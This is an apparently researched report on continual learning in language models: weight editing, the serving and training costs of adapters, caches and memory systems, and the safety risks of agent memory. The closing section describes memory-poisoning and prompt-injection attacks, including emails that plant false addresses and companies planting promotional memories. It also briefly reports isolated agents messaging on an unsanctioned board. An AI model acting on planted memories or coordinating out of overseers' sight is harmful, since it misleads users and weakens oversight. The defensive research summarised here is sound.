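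*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) traces the idea of editing chosen weights to work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who located and rewrote individual facts inside a GPT model in 2022 and extended the method to many facts at once a year later. In the MIT experiment, a general-purpose language model located the weights to edit.

Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model from Alibaba, often repeated itself until it ran out of space. IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, says that to repair the model, Astra could inspect and change its weights with Python code and run it on practice mathematics problems for up to 50 rounds. Astra traced the repetition to a pattern in the output of the 15th and 19th layers, and weakened that pattern by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

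| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that ran out of space | 93% | 33.1% |

The last row largely explains the others. Before the edit, Qwen rarely finished an answer, so its scores didn't reflect how much mathematics it knew. The MIT team tried the same approach on Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that seldom repeats itself, and its MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7%. The edit stopped Qwen's repetition but taught it little or no mathematics. The improvement on IFEval isn't good evidence that the model lost nothing, because ending the repetition would raise almost any score and could hide a smaller loss.

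*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), from the Alan Turing Institute in London, examines the MIT team's claims. It cites a critic who found that Qwen's improvement shrinks sharply under other sampling settings, which control how the model picks its words, so a user might get part of the benefit without editing any weights. It also notes that the MIT team ran most of its experiments only once.

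Their own tests examined a separate claim, that Astra can write a small network from scratch. Astra's networks played the video game Breakout well, but they were ordinary programs translated into weights. Two models translated one of them back into Python, and the code made the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. Every model they tried scored higher when it wrote the program as code rather than as weights. For this kind of skill, a script in external memory would work better and be easier to read.

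Recognising handwritten digits is harder to reduce to rules. Astra's networks got about 50% right, compared with 82% for comparing each image with the average image of each digit and 97% for ordinary training. So far, direct writing does worst on skills that are hard to state as rules, which are the skills that best justify changing the weights.

Other researchers have tried to edit language models in the same way, with mixed results. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested frontier agents on a new benchmark of 42 tasks. The agents could write working control networks but could not yet patch language models. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports better results. In models with 7 billion parameters, edits averaged 89.7% on the target tasks, compared with 73.0% for LoRA, and only the large edits did damage.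 But the average covers only the six runs that finished, and the editing models relied partly on what they already knew about the tasks. The paper concludes that the method makes updates easier to interpret but not more accurate.

An edit that raises a score doesn't prove that the editor understood the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that the editor may have found the change by trial and error. *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?* (2026) replaces the language model with a fixed algorithm and applies it to models of up to 27 billion parameters and to larger ones. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* adds that the models in the MIT post are thousands of times smaller than Astra.

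### How far repeated updating has been shown to work

Most of the direct edits were single repairs, but a system that learns for years would need thousands of updates on top of one another. *Self-WSP* (2026) comes closer. Its model edits its own weights over several rounds, starting each round from the edits it has kept. The model checks every edit on two batches of practice questions, which protects the skill it is practising but not its other skills.

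No single experiment sets the record, because researchers have tended to test either many updates or large models. Lin and colleagues' study clearly demonstrates many updates, with 1,000 facts in one test and 1,824 passages in the other, but its model had only 1.3 billion parameters. Some fact-editing studies report longer sequences of much narrower changes. The self-distilled model in the July 2026 comparison had 8 billion parameters but went through only three subjects. The 27-billion-parameter model that rewrote its own weights in November doesn't count, because its gains did not build up across sessions.

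AI companies may already do this on a much larger scale between releases. Goworek and colleagues sent the same 12 texts to several models and compared the token counts. The counts for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra matched one another, as did those for Claude Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. A new base model often comes with a new tokenizer, so each company may have kept training one base model through several releases. This is only indirect evidence, since a company can also reuse a tokenizer for a new base model. If the companies did keep training the same base models, frontier models can go through several large updates and still improve overall, though the companies choose the data and test each version before releasing it.

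## What frozen and changing weights cost to run

A model that learns something new without forgetting anything still needs hardware to run on. If all users share the same update, running the model costs almost the same as before. Giving each user a private update can cost far more, depending on how many weights each update changes.

### Why one set of weights is cheap to share

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the GPUs (the processors that run most large models) read the weights from memory, which is 140 GB for a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights. Reading a weight takes longer than the arithmetic done with it, so the GPUs can apply each weight to many users' tokens in little extra time, a technique called batching.

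Suppose a group of GPUs can read 14 TB a second. Reading a model's 140 GB of weights once per token takes 10 milliseconds, so a single user gets at most 100 tokens a second. If 50 users share each read, the GPUs can produce nearly 5,000 tokens a second in total. But if each user had private weights, the GPUs would need half a second to generate one token for everyone, and the 50 copies would fill 7 TB of memory.

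Batching doesn't help with the KV cache, because each user's conversation has its own. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that the peak output of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a single GPU fell by a factor of 77 when the context grew from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens. A frozen model that relies on very long prompts therefore loses much of the benefit of sharing its weights.

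Shared weights also let any server take any request, so if one fails, another can handle its requests. With private weights, the provider must either send each user to a server that holds her copy or first load that copy onto another server. Over a link that carries 50 GB a second, loading a 140 GB copy takes about three seconds.

Finally, servers can reuse cached prefixes. If every conversation with a chatbot opens with the same 10,000 tokens of instructions, a server can process them once and reuse the result for everyone. The saving depends on how often prompts begin with the same text. *KVShareArena* (Shi, Zheng and Lou, 2026) cites a commercial retrieval service where exact prefix caching could serve only 8% of requests.

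### The size of a cache, an adapter and a copy

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads of size 128. For every token, each head stores a key and a value, and each 16-bit number takes two bytes:

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or 320 KiB

A context of 128,000 tokens therefore needs about 42 GB. Eyuboglu and colleagues give 84 GB for a Llama model of this size, twice the figure calculated from the published dimensions.

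A LoRA adapter adds two thin matrices to each large one. At rank 16, a matrix with d inputs and h outputs gets 16 × (d + h) extra numbers. Across all of this model's linear layers, that comes to 207 million numbers, or 0.41 GB.

*KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026) estimates the storage needed for an assistant that exchanges 30,000 tokens a day with its user. A year of conversation takes up 49 MB as text. Keeping the caches as well, so that the model never has to reread old conversations, would take between 0.34 and 3.6 TB, depending on the model. A model shaped like Llama 3 is at the top of that range.

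| What the provider keeps | For one user | For 100,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| A year of conversation as text | 49 MB | 4.9 TB |
| A rank-16 adapter | 0.41 GB | 41 TB |
| The cache for 128,000 tokens | 42 GB | 4,200 TB |
| A private copy of the weights | 140 GB | 14,000 TB |
| The caches for a year of conversation | 3.6 TB | 360,000 TB |

The adapter takes up as much memory as the cache for about 1,260 tokens. If training could replace more than that many tokens of notes in a user's prompt, the adapter would save GPU memory while she was using the model.

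A stored cache is worth keeping only if it is used often enough. *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) compares the cost of processing a document each time with the cost of storing and loading its cache. Suppose processing costs 20 cents, loading and transferring the cache costs 4 cents, and a month's storage costs 84 cents. Each use of the cache saves 16 cents. Processing the document once and storing its cache for the month costs 104 cents, so the cache pays for itself on the seventh use that month.

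### Operations and memory for training

A model with N weights uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition per token, or about 2N operations. Training does the same calculation and then works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error. The backward part takes about 4N operations, for a total of 6N. Training an adapter takes closer to 4N in total, because the system doesn't need gradients for the frozen weights. These rough figures leave out attention's comparisons between tokens, which take much more computation in long texts.

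By this rule, one training pass over a text takes about as much compute as reading it three times. Suppose a user makes 30 requests a day and the software adds 2,000 tokens of notes to each. Without caching, the model reads 60,000 tokens of notes a day. One training pass over the day's 30,000 tokens of conversation takes as much compute as reading 90,000 tokens, or a day and a half of notes. A single pass is practical, but a model may need many passes, or a large amount of practice material, before it learns anything reliably.

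Training also needs more memory. Adam, a widely used optimiser, requires storing a gradient and two running averages for each weight it trains. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) reports that these extras quadruple the memory for the numbers being trained. At that ratio, full training of the 70-billion-parameter model needs 560 GB, and common setups that keep more precise copies need about 1.1 TB. An adapter needs only 1.7 GB on top of the frozen 140 GB. Both methods also need memory for the intermediate results of each training batch.

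### Why new weights make old caches invalid

A model computes each token's keys and values by multiplying its internal representation of the token by some of its weights. If the weights change, the same text gives different keys and values, so the updated model has to process the text again. If only later layers changed, the cached keys and values from earlier layers would remain valid, because earlier layers don't use the output of later ones. TTT-E2E, for example, changes only the last quarter of its blocks, so about three-quarters of a cache would remain valid.

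Shi and colleagues tested how well a model answers questions using a cache written by a different version of itself. They cached documents separately and then combined the caches, which by itself lowers accuracy somewhat, and compared methods for recovering the lost accuracy. With most methods, switching to another version's cache lowered the F1 score by less than 0.02 on average. With one method that relied on a trained adapter, the score fell by up to 0.146, a large drop given that having the documents raised the score by 0.29 to 0.47. Retraining the adapter restored the accuracy but took about 20 GPU-hours for each new version. Using a cache from a model with a different pretraining run lowered scores by up to 0.32.

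Approximate reuse may therefore work after a modest update, but a provider that wants the same answers as a fresh reading has to recompute everything. Kfir and Kfir's design keeps the original text for this reason and rebuilds the caches in the background. On a GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the 70-billion-parameter model would need about 64 minutes to reread one user's year of conversation. For a million users, that is more than a million GPU-hours after every release, whereas stored text notes don't need to be rebuilt.

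Private adapters cause a similar problem even when they never change. The keys and values for the chatbot's 10,000 tokens of instructions take up 3.3 GB, and all users of the same weights can share one copy. If 50 users each have their own adapter on all the linear layers, the server needs 50 different versions, which take up 164 GB.

*PrefillShare* (2026) avoids this duplication by having one shared module process the prompt for several specialised models, which are trained to generate answers from its cache. With four models, this cut the cache for each session's prompt from 2.0 GiB to 0.5 GiB. The one-time training took 2.0 to 7.1 GPU-hours. This design limits continual learning because the shared module has to stay the same, so only the models that generate answers can learn from experience.

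### Running many adapters on one base model

The simplest way to use an adapter is to add its numbers to the base weights. This makes the adapter free to run but creates a full copy of the model, and the provider loses batching across users. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *S-LoRA*, keep the two parts separate:

h = xW + xAB

Here x is the incoming list of numbers for a token, W is a base matrix, and A and B are the adapter's thin matrices. The server computes xW for everyone in the batch together, then xAB with each user's own adapter. In the earlier example, the server reads 21 GB for 50 different adapters on top of the 140 GB of base weights, so each pass takes about 11.5 milliseconds instead of 10.

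S-LoRA keeps all the adapters in the server's ordinary memory and moves only those needed for the current batch to the GPU. It predicts from the queue which adapters it will need next and loads them while the GPU is still working. At 0.41 GB each, about 2,400 adapters would fit in 1 TB of memory. Sheng and colleagues tested Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and served thousands of adapters on a single GPU or across several. S-LoRA produced up to four times as much output as vLLM, a popular serving program with only basic adapter support at the time, and up to 30 times as much as Hugging Face's PEFT library.

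Other early systems confirmed that this works in practice. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a public website that served 25 fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B to thousands of users from one GPU. With very large collections of adapters, the server spends more time moving them in and out of GPU memory. *Compress then Serve* (2024) reports that compressing more than 1,000 adapters made serving them 1.6 times as fast and preserved 80% of the base model's output.

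Adapters therefore solve most of the batching problem, as long as they stay small. This technique would help less with a design such as Hope, because almost all of Hope's parameters can change in each session, as *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out.

### Training a small cache for a long document

Cartridges are a compromise between putting a document in the prompt and training it into the weights. Eyuboglu and colleagues freeze the model and train a small set of keys and values, called a cartridge, to replace the document's much larger KV cache. The server loads the cartridge as if it were the cache of an ordinary prompt.

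The researchers first trained the cartridge to predict the document's next word. It memorised the text almost perfectly in 107 times less memory than the full cache, but answered other kinds of question badly. They then had the model generate questions about short sections of the document and answer them. They trained the cartridge until the model's predictions with it matched those the model made with the section in its context. On average, these cartridges matched the accuracy of reading the full text with 38.6 times less memory, and the GPU could produce 26.4 times as many tokens a second when many users had different documents.

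The model also answered questions about the document better with a cartridge than with a LoRA adapter that used the same amount of memory, and the cartridge reduced its performance on other tasks less. Enlarging the adapter from 0.15 to 1.06 GB lowered the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 54.7% to 45.3%. Enlarging the cartridge by a similar amount lowered the score by only 0.4 points.

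Training uses the most compute. A good cartridge for an 8-billion-parameter model took about 30 minutes to train on eight GPUs, or four GPU-hours. If an answer takes two GPU-seconds with the full cache and a twenty-sixth of that with the cartridge, the cartridge saves about 1.92 GPU-seconds per answer, and the total saved matches the training compute after roughly 7,500 questions. If the server would otherwise also reread the document for every question, using another ten GPU-seconds each time, the cartridge saves about 11.92 GPU-seconds per answer, and the total matches after about 1,210 questions.

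A cartridge suits a tax code or a software manual that thousands of people consult. It is much less useful for one person's notes, because she may change them daily and ask only a few questions between changes. It also works with only one set of weights, so the developer may have to retrain it when the base model changes.

Separately trained cartridges don't always work well together. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of them, and the model could answer questions that needed both documents. But when Hardalov and colleagues, at Amazon, loaded 20 separately trained cartridges of patient records, the model got only 26.0% of multiple-choice questions right, compared with 37.5% with no records at all. Training the 20 together, so that the model learned to ignore irrelevant ones, raised the score to 77.8%. A hospital that adds a patient every hour would therefore need a way to train each new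 cartridge alongside the old ones using little compute.

A retrieval system can choose a few cartridges for each question instead of loading them all. On the patient records, this matched the best score for ordinary text retrieval with 3.7 times fewer tokens. But dense tables compressed poorly. On questions about company accounts, the right cartridge, at one-twentieth of the document's length, scored 45.0%, compared with 66.8% for the full text.

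### What writing and searching notes costs

External memory also takes time and computation to run, and some systems do a great deal of work before anyone asks a question. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan and colleagues, 2026) measured ten memory systems, including one that puts the whole history into the prompt. Its main test used five conversation histories of about 360,000 tokens, each with 60 questions. For the results below, one GPU ran everything, with Qwen3-32B as the language model. The times and calls cover building all five memories and answering all 300 questions.

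| System | What it stores | Accuracy | Total time | Model calls | Energy per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keyword index of the text | 47.0% | 16 min | 300 | 4 kJ |
| GraphRAG | Graph of people, things and relations | 46.0% | 1.8 h | 3,215 | 15 kJ |
| HippoRAG v2 | Linked passages and facts | 44.3% | 44 min | 2,743 | 10 kJ |
| A-Mem | Notes that the model links and revises | 42.7% | 11.8 h | 19,230 | 116 kJ |
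| embedRAG | Embeddings of the text | 39.8% | 14 min | 610 | 4 kJ |
| SimpleMem | Condensed entries | 36.0% | 3.9 h | 4,447 | 51 kJ |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 32.0% | 4.0 h | 4,538 | 51 kJ |
| Letta | Notes the model manages through tools | 27.7% | 14.4 h | 18,394 | 186 kJ |
| MIRIX | Separate stores for different kinds of memory | 20.0% | 6.0 h | 7,655 | 145 kJ |

These differences don't show up in accuracy scores alone. HippoRAG v2 and A-Mem are less than two points apart in accuracy, which could easily be chance with 300 questions, but A-Mem used 11 times as much energy in total. BM25 was the most accurate and took only slightly longer than embedRAG, the fastest. BM25 did well partly because finding exact words helps on this benchmark. Omri and colleagues found that its lead narrowed or disappeared on harder kinds of task.

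Most systems that use a language model to write memories used more energy on writing than on answering all the questions. Mem0 used about 1,050 kJ to build the memory for one history, while BM25's index took 32 joules. In return, Mem0 found what it needed and began its answer in about 0.1 seconds, compared with 22.6 seconds for SimpleMem, which plans its search and repeats it if necessary. BM25 used about 2 kJ in total to answer each question, so even if Mem0's answers took no energy, it would have to answer about 540 questions about each history before its total energy use fell below BM25's.

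The long running times overstate the cost for a large provider. Mem0 processed its facts one at a time, which left most of the GPU idle. Ten copies sharing the hardware completed 9.6 times as much work as one. The gain was only 1.4 times for HippoRAG v2, which already sent its work in large batches. A provider can also save money by using a smaller model to write the memories. GraphRAG's accuracy hardly changed with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, but MIRIX failed completely because it needs tool calls that the small model couldn't produce.

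Slow writes can also leave memory out of date. In another test, a new session began every five seconds and sometimes depended on the one before. BM25 stored each session in about a millisecond, while Mem0 and MIRIX took around ten seconds, and some writes took more than 100 seconds. At those speeds, the software had to either make the user wait or answer from a memory that lacked the latest session.

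Storage and computation grow with the history. At a million tokens per user, 100,000 users need between 0.7 and 6.2 TB of storage, much less than the 41 TB for their adapters. But none of the systems deleted old material by default. For Letta, A-Mem and MIRIX, the number of tokens the model processed grew faster than the history, because each new memory had to be compared with a larger store.

Omri and colleagues didn't test any system that changes its weights, so this comparison is only a rough estimate. One training pass of a 32-billion-parameter model over a 360,000-token history would take about three minutes, assuming six operations per parameter per token and 400 trillion operations a second. A GPU drawing 700 watts would use about 120 kJ in that time, far less than Mem0's writing stage, although full training would need several GPUs to hold the optimiser's state. Four GPU-hours of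 cartridge training would use about 10,000 kJ, even with a much smaller model. Neither approach therefore always uses less energy, and the energy needed to change weights depends mainly on how much training the model needs.

### Testing and tracking many versions

Testing a private update can take more computing time than training it. Suppose a provider runs the 3,000-question safety test from the hospital example on each user's adapter, at 2,000 tokens per question. On the 70-billion-parameter model, at the same speed as before, the test takes about 35 GPU-minutes, while a full training pass over the day's 30,000 tokens takes about half a minute. If a million users received a new adapter every night, the tests would occupy more than 24,000 GPUs around the clock.

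A 30-question test would take only about 20 seconds, but a perfect score would show only that the rate of dangerous errors was probably below 10%. The provider could instead run the full test on 1,000 adapters chosen at random. If all of them passed, it could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the million adapters would fail. Nearly 3,000 users could still have a faulty adapter, and the provider wouldn't know which users they were.

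The provider also has to keep earlier versions so that it can undo a bad update. Thirty nightly versions of a shared model take 4.2 TB. Thirty versions of a private adapter take 12 GB, or about 12,000 TB for a million users. Loading an old adapter takes a fraction of a second, but the provider must also keep that adapter's base model and discard any caches the faulty version wrote.

Replacing the base model costs more when users have private adapters, because the provider has to retrain every adapter, whereas notes carry over to the new model. Retraining one adapter with a single pass over a user's year of conversation would take about two GPU-hours, or two million GPU-hours for a million users, before any testing.

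Most of these costs depend on the number of versions, so sharing an adapter within a group reduces them. A provider with 1,000 adapters, each for a company or a profession, would need about 580 GPU-hours a night to run the full test on all of them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* predicts that weight updates will first be used where a developer can compute them offline and share them among many users.

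The essay also argues that a private copy could be worth its cost to a large company, since one senior engineer may cost more than $200,000 a year. Four GPUs with 80 GB of memory each could hold a 140 GB copy and leave 180 GB for caches. Renting them at $3 an hour per GPU would cost about $105,000 a year. Training and testing would add to the cost, but hundreds of employees could share the copy.

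## Safety risks of memory kept outside the weights

Notes stored as text are easy to keep and still work after a change of model, but whatever an agent saves, including mistakes, outdated facts and text an attacker wrote, can influence every later session.

### How one message can affect later sessions

A language model receives instructions and information as the same kind of text, and it sometimes confuses the two. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The attack usually ends with the session if the agent has no memory, but an agent that saves what it read can act on the hidden instructions weeks later, when the original document is no longer in its context.

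*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) describes an attack that starts with an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address. When the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the agent sends the message to the attacker. The attacker needs no access to the user's account or the memory store, and the user's request is harmless.

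Such an attack has to get through three stages. The agent must store the false memory, the software must retrieve it for a later request, and the model must act on it:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(retrieved, if stored) × P(used, if retrieved)

If an attack's stages succeed 90%, 50% and 60% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 27% of the time. A very high success rate in a study's summary often covers only the storage stage.

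### What the attack studies measured

In MINJA, a 2025 attack, an ordinary user plants false entries in a memory that many people share. Xu and colleagues quote a 98.2% success rate for storing these entries. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on an agent that looks up hospital records, trying to make it return a different patient's data. When the memory started empty, this worked 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B. With six legitimate entries already in memory, the rates fell to about 7% and 0%. They rose to 38% and 27% when the software retrieved ten entries per question instead of three.

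This retest used one pair of patients and two small models. Its software also ranked entries by how closely their spelling matched the question, which favoured the legitimate ones. A memory full of legitimate entries may offer less protection in other systems. Xu and colleagues cite PoisonedRAG, an attack on document search that succeeded 90% of the time when five false texts per targeted question were added to a collection of millions.

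Torres and colleagues tested five memory systems with four models in a simulated office, where each memory already held a week of ordinary work. The agents stored about 98% of the attacks that arrived by email or calendar invitation and acted on about 60%. The lowest rate was 28%, for a system that treats memories as past examples rather than facts. In *MemPoison* (2026), false memories steered ten agents towards the attacker's answer in 55% to 67% of cases. The same agents completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly when their memory was clean, so an ordinary competence test would not have revealed the weakness.

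*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six larger models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which now have successors. Each model read a document containing a hidden attempt to plant a false memory about the user. When the models controlled their own memory, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs, and 91.5% of the memories meant to change its actions. Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% of the first kind and 6.5% of the second. GPT-5.5 had stored fewer than 5% of the memories from an older attack, so resistance to a known attack is weak evidence of resistance to a new one. GPT-5.5's storage rate also dropped when the researchers ran it in software modelled on Claude's or Gemini's, so the product around a model also affects how vulnerable it is.

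The false memories did the most harm when the user later raised the same subject. The software then retrieved them at least 90% of the time, compared with at most 18% for unrelated requests. Across all three stages, attacks succeeded 3% to 66% of the time on related agent tasks, depending on the model, and 41% to 74% of the time in conversations about related preferences and beliefs. On unrelated requests, attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time for any model.

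Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public ChatGPT and Claude websites. Each product saved the false memory in 24 cases, which shows that the weakness exists in products people use. They had chosen attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so 24 out of 25 isn't a typical success rate.

### Attempts to plant advertising

In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to plant promotional memories in real users' AI assistants. Over 60 days, its security researchers found 50 different prompts from 31 companies, which had put them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the user's own assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The companies were legitimate businesses, some in health and finance, and free software made the buttons easy to add.

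Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many memories changed. It noted that results varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. The motive is still informative, because a user whose assistant recommends one lender slightly too often has little reason to suspect anything.

### How small risks add up

An agent may read thousands of messages and pages in a year. Xu and colleagues give a simple formula for the chance that at least one of them leaves a harmful memory:

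1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Here p is the chance that one item of outside content puts something harmful in the memory store, where the agent could later retrieve it, and N is the number of items the agent reads. If p is 0.001 and N is 1,000, the chance that no item does this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the chance of at least one harmful memory is about 63%. An agent that reads 40 emails a day would read 1,000 in 25 days.

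The formula treats every item as an independent risk of the same size, which is unrealistic. If attackers instead target 5% of users, for whom p is 0.02, and ignore everyone else, the average risk per item is still 0.001. But after 1,000 items, nearly all the targeted users have a harmful memory and nobody else does, so the share of users affected is 5%, not 63%.

The formula also assumes that nobody detects or deletes harmful memories. If each memory expired after the agent had read 50 more items, the chance that the store held a harmful one at any given moment would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. A stored memory does no damage until the software retrieves it and the model acts on it. Xu and colleagues present the formula as a conditional model, not as an estimate for real products. It is more useful for comparing safeguards than for predicting attacks.

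### Harm without an attacker

Many wrong memories have ordinary causes. A user moves house or changes her mind, and the old note stays. ChatGPT's 2026 memory has reduced this problem but not solved it. Ding and colleagues add that an agent may save a procedure that worked once and repeat it where it no longer fits. For example, an agent that once cleared an error by restarting a server might restart it again during a sale.

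An accurate record of a user's beliefs can also make answers worse by encouraging sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) wrote artificial conversations in which a user expresses a misconception. They then asked a model a question on the same subject, giving it either the full conversation or the memories that one of three commercial systems had extracted from it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without this context switched to the user's wrong answer. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

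| What the model received with the question | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Memories from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Memories from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

It took very little text to produce the large effect. On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied an average of 1.3 memories, or 47 tokens.

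Bensal and colleagues think the main cause is that extraction keeps the user's claim and drops the assistant's correction. In a further test on moral questions, Mem0's rate was 43.7% when the assistant supported the user's mistake and 42.1% when it objected, while Zep's fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, Mem0's rate dropped to 6.9%. The models also relied heavily on correct memories, which turned 72% to 87% of wrong moral answers into right ones. The researchers gave every user in the main test a misconception, so the rates in everyday use are probably much lower.

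For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chats from 38 students at US colleges, about 90 messages per student. They asked five models for personal advice with and without a memory profile of the student. The profiles made three models more agreeable, with increases of 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout did become more agreeable after artificial conversations unrelated to the student, so extra text alone can have some effect. Stored profiles often increase sycophancy, but GPT-5.1's result suggests that developers can avoid this increase.

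*PersistBench* (2026) identifies another route to sycophancy, in which a model defers to a user because its memory describes her as an expert, even when her opinion is clearly wrong. An assistant should use a stored preference for vegetarian food when recommending restaurants, but it shouldn't change a medical answer to match a user's stored belief about vaccines. A memory system could help by recording whether each entry is a preference, a belief or a checked fact, and whether the assistant disagreed at the time. Bensal and colleagues report that keeping the assistant's replies and summarising the conversation as a whole reduced sycophancy without harming factual recall.

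### Leaks between contexts and users

An accurate memory can still appear in the wrong place. If a user discusses an illness in a private chat and her assistant later uses that memory to draft a work email, the email might reveal the illness to her manager. Ding and colleagues warn that private memories can also leak from one user to another when a system doesn't enforce limits on who may use them. In the hospital agent that Sunil and colleagues tested, all the staff shared one memory, so a false entry from one person could also change what everyone else saw.

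Keeping agents' official memories separate may not isolate them, because models with frozen weights can still gain shared state through any place where they can both read and write. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board.

### Easier to poison, easier to repair

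A mistake in a stored entry is usually easier to correct than one in the weights. Suppose a company learns that someone used an email to plant a false address in its AI system's memory. If the system records the source of each entry, staff can find every entry that came from the email, check which sessions used those entries, and correct them the same day.

But someone has to notice a problem before they can fix it. A false note that the user prefers a certain brand looks just like a true one, and Microsoft warns that people may not know how to check. Outside content can also enter a memory store directly, whereas it reaches the weights only if someone trains on it. For these reasons, Xu and colleagues do not rank either kind of storage as safer overall.

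### Safeguards and how well they work

Many false memories contain no instructions, so a prompt-injection filter, the most obvious defence, can miss them. In tests by Torres and colleagues, a specialised detector caught none of their attacks, while a general model caught 85% of those phrased as orders but only 6% of those phrased as polite information. A better defence is to check who supplied the information and what could go wrong if it is false. This requires provenance, a record of where each memory came from.

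Torres and colleagues built a write check of this kind, which decides whether to save each new memory. In the strictest version, a model scores the memory on seven points, including how trustworthy the source is, whether the memory contradicts earlier ones, and whether it could redirect the agent's behaviour. A second model checks for signs that the attacker has manipulated the first. On three of the four models tested, this cut the share of attacks stored to an average of 15%. The fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, handled the checklist poorly and let 77% through. When the researchers also screened memories at retrieval, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on the three stronger models and 20% of the time on Llama. The agents lost little of their usefulness.

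In the accumulation formula, a write check that lets through 15% of attacks lowers p, the chance that any one item leaves a harmful memory, from 0.001 to 0.00015. The chance of at least one harmful memory after 1,000 items falls from 63% to 14%, but still reaches 78% after 10,000. Even a good write check mostly delays harmful memories, so the operator also needs ways to find and remove the ones that get through.

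The attackers in that study did not know about the defence. Pulipaka and colleagues tested defences that only change the text the model receives, and let the attackers adapt to them. The table gives the share of false preferences and beliefs that each model stored. Every row except the first shows the result after the attacker adapted.

| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi K2.6 |
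|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.8% | 64.2% | 95.0% |
| Simple warning against saving memories from outside text | 93.2% | 90.4% | 6.6% | 98.8% |
| Warning refined with GEPA, the prompt-rewriting method | 2.6% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Labels that mark outside text as untrusted | 84.0% | 4.8% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| Simple warning and labels | 26.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

The refined warning had held Kimi K2.6 to 6.2% before the attacker adapted. Labels worked very well on GPT-5.5 but badly on GPT-5.4, so a developer has to repeat the safety tests after every change of model, even if the notes carry over.

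A check can also fail because the same attack fools the model doing the checking. Sunil and colleagues had one model act as both the agent and its guard, giving each new memory a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 entries, of which 54 were attacks, and gave every one a perfect score. The system was meant to trust entries less as they aged, but in a simulation of later retrieval, the false entries' perfect scores kept them all above the cut-off.

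Researchers have tested other safeguards less thoroughly:

- **Scoping** limits a memory to one user, project or task, so a false address saved during a sales project can't affect payroll.
- **Expiry** removes a memory after a set time unless someone confirms it. This helps with stale facts as well as attacks, but it can also delete a rule that still matters.
- **Audit logs** record which memories the agent used for each action, so that an investigator can trace a bad decision to its source.
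- **Rollback** returns the memory to an earlier version.

Ding and colleagues propose a test called the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, which scores both a system's answers and how well it changes and repairs its stored state. Their pilot showed that current memory software doesn't expose some of the information an evaluator would need. A buyer may therefore be unable to confirm that a product's deletion or rollback works, even if the vendor offers both.

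### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting the false address from the agent's memory may not get rid of it. The email that supplied it is still in the user's inbox, and the agent may reread the email next week and save the same address. A background process that reviews old chats could also restore the entry. Copies may remain too, as the note did in the penicillin example. The agent may have written the address into a project summary, a saved procedure and a calendar invitation, some of them in words that a search for the original note would miss. A diagnosis that a patient has deleted for privacy can survive in the same way.

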